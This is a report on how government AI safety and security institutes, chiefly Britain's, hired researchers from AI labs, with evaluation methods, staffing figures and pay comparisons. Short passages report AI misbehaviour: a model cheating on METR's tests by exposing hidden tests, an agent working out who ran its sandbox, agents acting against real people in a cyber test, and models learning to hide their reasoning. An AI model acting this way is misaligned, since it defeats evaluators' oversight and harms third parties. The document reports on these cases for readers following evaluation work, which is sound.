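# How government AI safety and security institutes recruited researchers from AI labs and industry

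## What the institutes do and whom they needed to hire

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain opened the first in November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own the same week. By early 2025 the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France and India had each founded or announced something similar. The institutes test models built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which are known as frontier labs because they train the most capable general-purpose systems. In 2023 hardly anyone outside those companies had built such a system, so governments that needed staff who understood the technology had an obvious reason to recruit from the companies they wanted to test.

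### The bodies and their names

| Country | Name or names | Founded | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Frontier AI Taskforce (2023); AI Safety Institute (November 2023); AI Security Institute (from 14 February 2025) | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| United States | AI Safety Institute; Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (from June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (from autumn 2026) | November 2023 (announced) | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Department of Commerce |
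| European Union | European AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre (2022); Singapore AI Safety Institute (from May 2024) | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
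| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the Ministry of Science and ICT |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | January 2025 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the Directorate General for Enterprises |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 (announced) | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |

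The European AI Office supervises companies under the EU's AI Act, while the British and American institutes test models by voluntary agreement.

The British and American bodies both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the American change as a break with "censorship and regulations". It also assigned the renamed American body, CAISI, to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. A year and a half later, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed nearly the same tasks, with "SI" in place of "AI". (Super intelligence is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).) Judging by these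 lists, the second renaming required no new kind of employee.

Most of these bodies belong to a network that also changed its name. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its name now includes "measurement, evaluation and science". AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including Australia and Kenya but not India. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) counts both India and China among the countries with similar institutes.

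### What it takes to test a model

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The British institute (UK AISI) described its methods in October 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Some of its tests are long sets of questions, and a second model grades the answers against guides written by human experts. Others give the model tools and a job, such as breaking into a practice computer and finding a hidden string of text. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get harmful help out of the model. Human uplift studies compare people who attempt a task with the model's help against people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

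UK AISI tested models in tiers. Automated tests came first and took a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result led to one to two weeks of hands-on testing, and a large jump in ability led to full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which could take several weeks. The institute says the automated tests give low confidence about the upper limit of a model's abilities. It also says its results are not "government safety certificates", and it never endorses a particular model as safe.

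Testers first need the right version of the model. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. UK AISI therefore wanted a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse, along with ways to switch off the surrounding safeguards and to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on examples the institute chose. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access by depth. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads replies. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gave each candidate next word, so the tester can estimate a success rate directly instead of sampling repeatedly. White-box access opens the whole network, including the internal signals that training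 uses to adjust it. Testers learn more from deeper access only if they know how to work inside a large model, and few civil servants did in 2023.

Outside evaluators also have little time with a model, often only days, according to Charnock and colleagues. UK AISI and the nonprofit Apollo Research had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. By UK AISI's own tiers, a week is enough for the automated tests and very little of the rest. The institute therefore wrote, reviewed and approved its tests, and even drafted the report, before the model arrived. This moves most of the skilled work into the months between releases, which is a reason to hire permanent staff rather than consultants who come in for the test.

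Some of the necessary knowledge had little to do with AI. Someone must write the chemistry questions and decide which answers are dangerous. Tests of whether a model would help a novice need prompts that sound like a novice's, and UK AISI suggested taking these from recorded conversations. Testers can't check directly whether a model would help someone cause mass harm, so they devise harmless stand-in tasks and need a biologist or chemist to judge whether those are fair substitutes. A model may be strong in one cyber specialism and weak in another, so a single test proves little. Mapping the routes to harm also requires sensitive information about hostile groups, which governments hold and companies mostly don't. This expertise wasn't concentrated in the frontier labs, so an institute could recruit from universities, defence laboratories or the intelligence services.

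The work also requires engineering. In June 2026 AISI released a guide to its own systems that divides this work into five layers: writing tests that others can repeat, isolating the model while it runs, managing and auditing calls to each company's servers, giving researchers a machine and data to work from, and hosting the largest openly available models on supercomputers. According to AISI, every team that attempts serious evaluation ends up developing most of this from scratch. Isolation is the hardest layer to get right, and ordinary government IT experience doesn't prepare anyone for it. AISI's *Blog* records that in spring 2026 an AI agent inside a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of a human operator. Later that year, agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and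 organisations.

### Judgement, and what a lab insider knows

The remaining requirement, and the hardest to write into a job description, is skill at elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, and several attempts with the best one kept. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes this as "part science, part craft" and cites research in which such techniques raised performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. An unskilled tester can therefore greatly underrate a model without ever knowing it. The institute's checklist sets out procedures for part of the craft and leaves the more intuitive part to a working group. People who had spent years getting large models to perform well already had that intuitive skill.

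Evaluation results can depend heavily on judgement, as a recent test by METR, a nonprofit evaluator in California, shows. METR (2026) measured the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without its guardrails, the model's raw written reasoning, a setup guide, and answers to a questionnaire. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same test harness. In one task it added code to its interim submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual rule, gave a horizon of about 11 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes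 gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-run trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

METR's other conclusion depended on knowing how OpenAI had trained the model. The model misbehaved fairly openly, which METR took as mildly good news because OpenAI had not trained against the model's written reasoning. Penalising bad thoughts in that reasoning may teach a model to stop writing them down. The same clean transcript could therefore come from a model that behaves well or from one that has learned to hide its bad thoughts, depending on a choice the company made months earlier. METR had faced this problem with GPT-5 in 2025, and its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" raised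 METR's confidence that the results were not misleading. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that testers who know what data a model was trained on can guess which dangerous skills to look for. Labs withhold such details because competitors could copy them.

The main reason to hire from the labs seems to be that people who have trained frontier models know which questions belong on the questionnaire and when an answer sounds evasive. UK AISI also wanted regular technical discussions with each company's own evaluators before and during a test, and those go better between people with the same background. Its job adverts were also open to people with other backgrounds. One advert, for AISI's team studying the inner workings of models, asked for expertise in technical AI safety or for "broader experience with frontier LLM research and development" (LLMs are large language models, the kind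 behind chatbots).

### The pool in 2023

Very few people had done any of this when Britain began hiring. The frontier labs had the engineers who trained the models, as well as small teams that tested the models for dangerous abilities. Universities such as Oxford, University College London, Berkeley and MIT had strong researchers, but they worked mostly on smaller or openly available models because no university could afford to train a frontier one. The nonprofits were tiny. The best known was the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, which Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded in 2021. Its evaluation team tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, then split off later that year and became METR. Apollo Research started in London the same year.

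These groups overlapped a lot. Christiano had come from a lab, and so had Geoffrey Irving, who led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining UK AISI in April 2024 as an early recruit. That autumn, Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that all safety work was short of people, and that the shortage was worst in technical work close to policy, especially among the small set of senior researchers. His post ends by inviting readers to apply, so the claim of scarcity is also an argument for joining. The claim is consistent with the size of the field, in which a handful of companies trained the models and, at a guess, a few dozen outsiders had ever tested one before release.

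### Four ways to bring someone in

Governments could recruit researchers from AI labs and industry in more than one way. AISI's *Careers* mentions secondments and consulting contracts beside its full-time jobs, and a lab employee could also take leave. The differences matter because UK AISI's case for outside testing rests partly on the absence of conflicts of interest.

A permanent or fixed-term hire resigns from the lab, with no promise of a job to return to, and draws a government salary. They may still hold shares in the lab, though, and someone on a two-year contract has reason to think about their next job, which may well be at a lab. Someone on secondment works at the institute while still employed, and usually paid, by their original employer. This raises little concern when the employer is a university or another government (the UK and US institutes agreed on "expert talent transfers"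 in April 2024), but it is awkward when the employer makes the models being tested. During a leave of absence, the lab stops paying the person's salary but keeps their job open, and they may or may not continue to accrue company shares, depending on the terms. An adviser, paid or unpaid, normally keeps their main job and works for the institute part-time.

A hire is financially independent of their old employer only if they have resigned, have no right to return and have given up any shares. For everyone else, the institute has to manage the conflict of interest, usually by keeping the person out of decisions that involve the company. Information also creates a risk. Institutes see unreleased models from several rivals, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review more than one company can carry know-how between them without meaning to. UK AISI keeps named lists of who may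 see what, with code names for each main company and each test. It also wants companies not to log its test questions, though this precaution is less useful if someone who wrote the questions goes back to work for the company.

An evaluator that employs its own staff may still not reach independent conclusions. METR's staff were its own employees, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams reviewed the GPT-5.6 Sol report under a non-disclosure agreement. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that were based on non-public information. It asked readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

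### Counting who came from a lab

The number of an institute's staff who "came from a lab" depends on the definition. It is close to zero if only current employers count, since only secondees, people on leave and some advisers still belong to a lab. It is higher if past employers count, and higher still if internships do, because many doctoral students spend a summer at a lab. A list of former employers also misses some academics' ties to companies that never employed them but gave them research grants or donated computing time. The narrowest useful definition counts as lab alumni only people whom a frontier lab once employed, and puts academics and nonprofit researchers in separate categories.

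Individual cases show how much the counting rule matters. Alexandra Souly works on UK AISI's red team and has contributed to tests of unreleased models. *Alexandra Souly (Alex)*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists Cambridge, University College London, an internship at CHAI (a Berkeley research centre) and an earlier job as a software engineer at Microsoft. She is an academic recruit by most rules, an industry recruit if any technology company counts, and a lab alumna only if Microsoft is a frontier lab. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI, so she belongs in any count of lab alumni, though perhaps not in a count of people who had trained or tested models there.

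AISI's own descriptions don't show what share of its staff came from AI labs. Its *About* describes its 100-plus technical staff as having experience from "industry, academic and nonprofit labs" but gives no breakdown. Elsewhere AISI advertises "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford", which groups a university with two companies. The share also depends on which staff are counted. Lab alumni are concentrated in technical and senior posts, so their share looks largest among research leaders, smaller among all technical staff, and smaller still when policy and operations staff are included.

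## Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce and its successor: who was hired from 2023

In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's government set up the taskforce that later became UK AISI. In June it chose as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. According to *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government gave the taskforce an initial £100 million and modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, giving it the same "agility and delegated authority". Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

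Hogarth had almost no researchers to lead. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the taskforce, employed about 1,500 civil servants. In September, in the first of his four progress reports, Hogarth counted one frontier AI researcher among them (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD to join in April. Rajkumar's job was to advise the technology secretary on AI policy, so it seems the department employed nobody to do frontier AI research.

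### How Hogarth found people

Hogarth and Rajkumar began hiring in July 2023. One candidate told them that they might get some good people but probably never someone like Geoffrey Irving, who then led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Hogarth (2024) recounted this in *AI Safety Institute* the following February, when he announced that Irving was joining. In a field this small, candidates judge an employer partly by who else has agreed to work there, so each well-known hire makes the next one easier. This helps explain why Hogarth publicised the names of new hires in the progress reports, all four of which included an invitation to apply. In September he wrote "We need more Nitarshans!", and in February he listed his research leaders by first name for anyone who would love to work with them.

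Hogarth also benefited from private networks. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its second report in October, after he visited AI companies and researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area. He wrote that researchers had been urging people they knew to join, without the taskforce's knowledge, and that others had used their goodwill with company leaders to promote its work. So some of the recruiting probably happened inside the labs. People without such contacts could express interest through a Google form or respond to LinkedIn adverts for engineers.

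Pay was the main obstacle to recruitment. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records Hogarth telling a House of Lords inquiry on 12 September 2023 that candidates could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector. He thought the prestige of a leading lab and the chance to learn there were also a huge draw. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in October. He also tried to match the labs' working conditions by offering early access to their models and computing power from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer planned for Bristol.

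Much of that offer was still a promise, and anyone who joined in the summer of 2023 did so before it was clear what they would be able to test. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes officials in Downing Street trying to work out what "early or priority access" meant after Sunak had announced the deal. The labs then refused to hand over their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network.

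Several of the first recruits didn't have to give up their old jobs. Yarin Gal became research director and remained an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme before the Bletchley summit and went back to academia within months. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang came on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit they had founded. An academic who keeps a university post gives up much less than a lab employee who leaves behind a salary and shares, which may be why professors were the first senior recruits Hogarth could announce.

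The taskforce also drew on people with lab experience who were not on its staff. Heidy Khlaaf of Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm and partner organisation, led the firm's joint work with the taskforce on cyber risks. She had earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language-model alignment team, sat on the advisory board. The taskforce had 11 partner organisations by October 2023 and more than 20 by February 2024.

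### Speed and the rules

Hogarth promised to hire "at start-up speed", but the Frontier AI Taskforce said in September 2023 that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". Formally, its spending came under the usual Treasury controls and its appointments under DSIT's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy. Departing staff would face the standard business appointment rules, which can delay or restrict an official's next job. In May 2024 Hogarth left readers "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome" and gave no details.

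The flexibility came from terms that the rules already allowed. Hogarth was an unpaid, part-time outsider with direct access to the prime minister, and Gal held two jobs. Pay was the other exception. By 2026, staff below the senior leadership could earn up to £145,000, according to The Star, and most civil servants earn far less.

Hogarth was the hardest case because he had invested in several AI companies, including Anthropic. He told a Lords committee that he and Sarah Munby, DSIT's top civil servant, had reviewed all his investments and agreed on remedies, including selling shares. He called this "reasonably expensive" for an unpaid job. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, encouraged him to get the details published for his own protection. He sold his Anthropic stake after he joined, forgoing any later gains. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May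 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion.

Some peers doubted the hiring plan. Baroness Harding thought Hogarth was building a single-discipline team, and she couldn't see how AI researchers alone would produce useful guardrails. He answered that the advisory board, whose members included the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, connected the researchers to national security, and that a start-up has to concentrate on a few things first. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who had worked at Amazon, said that a central expert group absorbs specialist knowledge quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of the organisation. Later hiring weakened Harding's objection more than Lawrence's. By May 2026 the institute employed former weapons inspectors, public health researchers and codebreakers alongside its computer scientists.

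### What the progress reports counted

Hogarth measured progress by his research team's total years of experience in frontier AI, which he called the "core KPI" (key performance indicator). He reported headcounts less regularly.

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined years of frontier experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | 10 | over 50 |
| October 2023 | no figure | 150 |
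| February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | no figure |
| June 2026 | over 100 | no figure |

The September headcount comes from Hogarth's evidence to the Lords, five days after the first report. He described these ten people as having "real frontier expertise", from PhD level up to professors. They averaged about five years of frontier experience each. The reports never define a year of frontier experience, so five years of doctoral work in a university may have counted the same as five years of training models at OpenAI. One senior appointment also raises the total sharply. The total can show that a team is experienced, but it shows little about where its members gained that experience.

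In October, Hogarth (2023) announced in *Second progress report* that the taskforce had tripled its research capacity in seven weeks and now had 150 years of experience. Tripling the number of people would have brought it to about 30, but he reported 23 the following February. The two claims most likely describe the same increase, from 50 to 150 years of experience.

February's figure of 23 is also a little ambiguous. In the report, it seems to be the size of the whole team, which Hogarth hoped to expand to 50 or 60 by the end of 2024. In the AI Security Institute's own index of posts, it is "23 new researchers" since October, which would put the total nearer to 30. Either way, growth in the team's combined experience had slowed, with only 18 years added between November and January, as the institute settled into its permanent form and two of its announced leaders moved on.

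The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) dropped the years measure and gave a headcount of more than 30, which is better for comparing the institute with other bodies. Hogarth did not explain the change.

### The senior technical staff

| Person | Previous employers | Joined | Role | Still there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | University of Oxford (kept his post) | Announced September 2023 | Research director | In post in May 2024; absent from the June 2026 list of leaders |
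| David Krueger | University of Cambridge | Announced September 2023 | Helped plan the research programme | Left by February 2024 |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | October 2023 | Chief technology officer from May 2024 | Vice-chair from autumn 2026 |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence; earlier Twitter | Announced October 2023 | Research director | Stepped aside by February 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | April 2024 | Research director, later chief scientist | Yes, in June 2026 |
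| Chris Summerfield | University of Oxford; long collaboration with DeepMind | Announced February 2024 | Research director, societal impacts | Yes, in June 2026 |

Irving was the recruit Hogarth most wanted. He had worked in machine learning for eight years when he joined. He had co-led a team at Google Brain that used neural networks to prove theorems, then worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. His best-known idea is "debate", in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can assess answers too difficult to check alone.

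Leung's governance work at OpenAI had covered regulation and safety protocols for future models, and her Oxford doctorate was on the same subject. She knew how a lab makes decisions about risk, which is useful to an institute that depends on the labs' cooperation. TIME wrote that the institute had "poached big-name researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind", a description that fits Irving better than Leung, whose field was policy.

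The two people who left before February 2024 had both come from outside the labs. Krueger returned to research and advocacy after six months. Chowdhury, who had organised a large public red-teaming event and previously led an AI ethics team at Twitter, had joined to work on the social effects of AI. Hogarth wrote that they would find "other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could concentrate on her other projects. Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience, took over societal impacts. The two recruits with lab careers both stayed for more than two years, which is some evidence that lab people do not treat a government post as a short break, though two people are far too few to settle the question.

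### San Francisco and the growth to over 100

Hogarth announced an office in San Francisco on 20 May 2024, the day before the AI summit in Seoul. The institute wanted to work closely with its American counterpart, and Hogarth also wanted to "tap global talent" on both sides of the Atlantic. Most frontier labs are in or near the city. Researchers there could now join the British institute without moving to London, though the pay gap remained. The office was also near the people who had been recommending the taskforce to their friends.

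The institute's published headcounts don't separate San Francisco staff from London staff, so the San Francisco office's contribution is hard to judge. Some Americans still moved to London, including Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team. After studying at Harvard, he chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

Staff could also come from other governments. The British and Canadian institutes agreed in May 2024 to create openings for secondments, and in September 2025 Britain and the United States promised to exchange talent between their institutes. These agreements would bring in people from the labs only if the partner had already hired them.

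By June 2026 the AI Security Institute said it had more than 100 technical staff, over three times as many as two years earlier, and a budget of £66 million a year. The Star had reported "roughly 100 employees" in total the month before, but it may have counted only technical staff, since the institute also has policy, operations and strategy teams. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, puts the British institute at more than three times the staff of the American one, with almost six times the funding. In October 2026 the government promised the institute a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

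### Who ran the institute

No former lab employee has been the institute's director. The first director, Oliver Ilott, was a civil servant who had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Hogarth hired him for his skill at building teams. The director managed the organisation and dealt with the rest of government, while the technical leaders decided how to test models. According to his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*, he became interim director general for AI at DSIT in August 2025 and remained responsible for the institute.

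Adam Beaumont replaced him as interim director in September 2025. Beaumont had worked in government since 2007 and had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, which intercepts communications, protects government networks and rarely publishes its work in journals. The institute confirmed the appointment only after journalists asked about it for Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. According to his official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, he had led an AI research lab and handled crises during major terrorist incidents.

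Transformer thought Beaumont's appointment would cement the institute's focus on national security. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, went further and called it a step "away from safety". That seems too strong, because the institute was already on this course. GCHQ's director had sat on the advisory board since 2023, when Hogarth told the Lords that national security risks came first. The institute had also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name seven months before Beaumont arrived. He stayed for less than a year.

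In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had advised the government on AI for years and helped to establish the institute. He had also founded Look After My Bills, a start-up that went through the Californian programme Y Combinator in 2018. Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he worked on programmes such as Homes for Ukraine before becoming head of safety in the original taskforce and later running the institute's technical research and evaluation teams. His career shows that people without a lab background can lead this work. By the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell were writing jointly as the institute's directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

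Ilott meanwhile moved to the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet to lead a new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). This body is separate from the 2023 taskforce. Leung, one of the institute's two best-known lab alumni, had divided her time between the institute and advising the prime minister on AI since August 2025. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, stepping back from the institute's daily running. She became its vice-chair and security adviser to Ilott's taskforce, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

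### How many came from the labs

The institute's phrase "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford" is accurate, but Irving, who had worked at both companies, and Summerfield, who was from Oxford, would be enough to make it so. Leung and Gal bring the total to four, though "alumni" fits Gal loosely because he still had his Oxford job when he joined. The phrase originally appeared in a sentence that put the technical staff at "over 30", which dates it to about May 2024. The institute still had that sentence on its website in early 2026, when the team was about three times as large.

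No official figure for the share of staff who came from AI labs seems to be public. Hogarth's evidence to the Lords gave a headcount but did not list former employers, and the four progress reports name only the people he most wanted to publicise. Papers' author lists could be a starting point, but they normally give current affiliations, so anyone counting would have to trace each career by hand.

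The progress reports name seven people who joined the technical side: Rajkumar, Gal, Krueger, Leung, Chowdhury, Irving and Summerfield. This excludes the two secondees, the advisory board and partner organisations. Leung and Irving, or 29% of the seven, had certainly worked for a frontier lab. Counting Summerfield for his work with DeepMind raises the share to 43%. Both figures are rough, and probably too high for the technical staff as a whole, because Hogarth had good reason to name the recruits from famous companies.

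In September 2023, before Leung or Irving arrived, Hogarth listed DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and CHAI as places where his researchers had gained experience. Only DeepMind is a frontier lab by the narrow definition, so at least one of the ten researchers, or 10%, had spent time at one. This is a rough minimum, because "experience" could mean an internship.

A reasonable guess is that between a tenth and a third of all technical staff are lab alumni, or very roughly 10 to 35 people in 2026. The guess is weakest for the most recent recruits, who make up most of the institute. The two whose backgrounds are easiest to find, Davies and his red-team colleague Alexandra Souly, are not lab alumni under the narrow definition.

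## Pay at the institutes and at the labs since 2023

Hogarth claimed that recruits could earn ten times as much in the private sector, a much wider gap than job adverts show. In 2026 the top salary in an OpenAI advert for a safety researcher was a little over twice the most that the British or American institute normally paid. The rest of the difference probably comes from company shares, which governments can't offer.

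### Britain: a salary plus an allowance

UK AISI's first job adverts, in November 2023, offered £85,000 to £135,000, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*. The average civil servant in London then earned about £39,000. The civil service sets salary bands centrally, so the institute kept to them and added an allowance. For a "Safeguard Analysis Lead" it offered a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290.

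AISI tells applicants that the allowance is an ordinary part of their pay and that they can spend it as they like. But the employer's pension contribution, 28.97%, is calculated on base salary alone. At the top of the scale, the contribution is about £21,600 a year, whereas it would be about £42,000 if it were calculated on salary and allowance together. The institute also keeps these jobs outside the civil service's standard pay framework for digital staff because, it says, the jobs require deep expertise in frontier AI.

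The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, sets out the full scale:

| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
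| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

Total pay at Level 7 is the maximum that The Star reported, and it hasn't changed since at least April 2025, when the job board Jobijoba copied an advert with the same total and a base salary of £68,770. The base had risen to £71,525 in the AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed in June 2026, and to £74,605 a month later in its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advert. The institute cut the allowance by the amount of each rise, so the two rises gave the best-paid technical staff about £1,700 a year in extra pension contributions and no extra cash.

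Many recruits start well below the maximum. The June post was on a team that studies whether models hide their reasoning or behave differently under test. The institute expected to fill it at level 4, or at level 5 for an exceptional candidate, which means £85,000 to £115,000 for someone with hands-on experience of research on large language models.

### The United States: bands under a ceiling

Most federal employees are on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, has its own pay-for-performance system with broader bands. In December 2025 it advertised for an AI research scientist in Washington or San Francisco, in band IV or V, at $120,579 to $195,200, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. Band IV required a year of specialised experience at the level of General Schedule grade 12, while band V required a year at grade 14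 and a record of designing and leading research on AI evaluation. NIST classed the job as "IT specialist", so applicants also had to show customer service experience.

The top of the range comes from a federal law that generally caps these salaries at level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees. The level IV rate is $197,200 (Federal Register, 2026). NIST advertised a research scientist post again in February 2026, at $121,785 to $197,200 (FreshGovJobs, *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems*, 2026).

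NIST adds a supplement for local labour markets of 33.94% in Washington and 46.34% in San Francisco. In its 2026 pay tables, band IV starts at $121,785 in Washington and $133,060 in San Francisco, but the highest salary in both cities is $197,200. The supplement therefore raises pay for a mid-level recruit in San Francisco but not for a senior one already at the ceiling. The British maximum is about $195,000 at The Star's exchange rate, so the two institutes' top salaries are almost the same.

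NIST has a special hiring power for these jobs, called direct-hire authority, but it makes hiring quicker without raising pay. In occupations with "a severe shortage of candidates", the agency can appoint someone without ranking the applicants or giving preference to military veterans. It has a separate authority to hire "critical technical experts". A Senate bill would extend that authority through 2035, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, and the U.S. Congress text of the bill has a section on expanding it. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Yusuf Mahmood (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, wants Congress to go further by creating a new authority for "Highly Qualified AI Experts" and a part-time reserve of technologists. Neither proposal would close much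 of the pay gap unless it allowed salaries well above $197,200.

In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentioned guest researcher arrangements at the American institute alongside federal jobs. A guest researcher can usually stay on another employer's payroll, which avoids the pay ceiling but raises the same concern as a secondment.

### The EU: pay by years of experience

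The EU AI Office hires most of its technical specialists as contract agents in Function Group IV, the group for graduate-level work. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for staff to start in 2027, offers them one-year contracts that the Commission can extend to six years in total. Basic pay in this group ranges from €4,449 to €9,335 a month, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions of the Officials* (2025).

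New recruits can't start near the top of that range, because the entry grade depends on years of professional experience. According to euemployment.eu, a guide to EU jobs, recruits with less than five years' experience enter at grade 13 (€4,449 a month), those with five to 17 years at grade 14 (€5,034), and those with more at grade 16 (€6,445). Staff reach the other grades only by promotion. A researcher who has trained frontier models for six years therefore starts at grade 14, on about €60,000 a year before allowances, as would a translator with six years' experience.

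Contract agents pay a lower EU tax instead of national income tax. The Commission deducts it from their pay, along with a small solidarity levy and pension and insurance contributions. Those who move to Belgium for the job can get an expatriation allowance of 16%. The website euemployment.eu estimates that a single newcomer at grade 14 takes home about €4,670 a month, or 80% of gross pay, while a single person who already lives in Belgium takes home about €3,960. A newcomer with a spouse and two children takes home about €6,520.

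Family circumstances can affect net pay more than experience does. For the AI Office's first round of technical hiring in 2024, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring* estimated net pay of €4,180 a month for a childless person with two years' experience who moved to Brussels. More than five years' experience added €490, bringing the total to €4,670, and two young children added another €1,500, bringing it to €6,170.

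The Commission has a little more freedom over pay for temporary agents, who fill posts that permanent officials normally hold. According to the European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2025), a vacancy notice for a legal team leader at the AI Office, the Commission normally recruits them at grade AD5, where basic pay is now €6,153 a month. It can offer AD6 or AD7 if the labour market requires it, and AD8 in "very exceptional circumstances". Even AD8 starts at about €107,000 a year, well below what a lab pays in cash.

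### What the labs pay

In May 2026 OpenAI advertised for a safety researcher on its Preparedness team, which studies severe risks from its models. The researcher would prepare for AI systems that help to build their successors, and the salary was $295,000 to $445,000, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. The work is close to what the institutes do, so the salaries can fairly be compared. The bottom of OpenAI's range is about 1.5 times the maximum at the British and American institutes, and the top is about 2.3 times.

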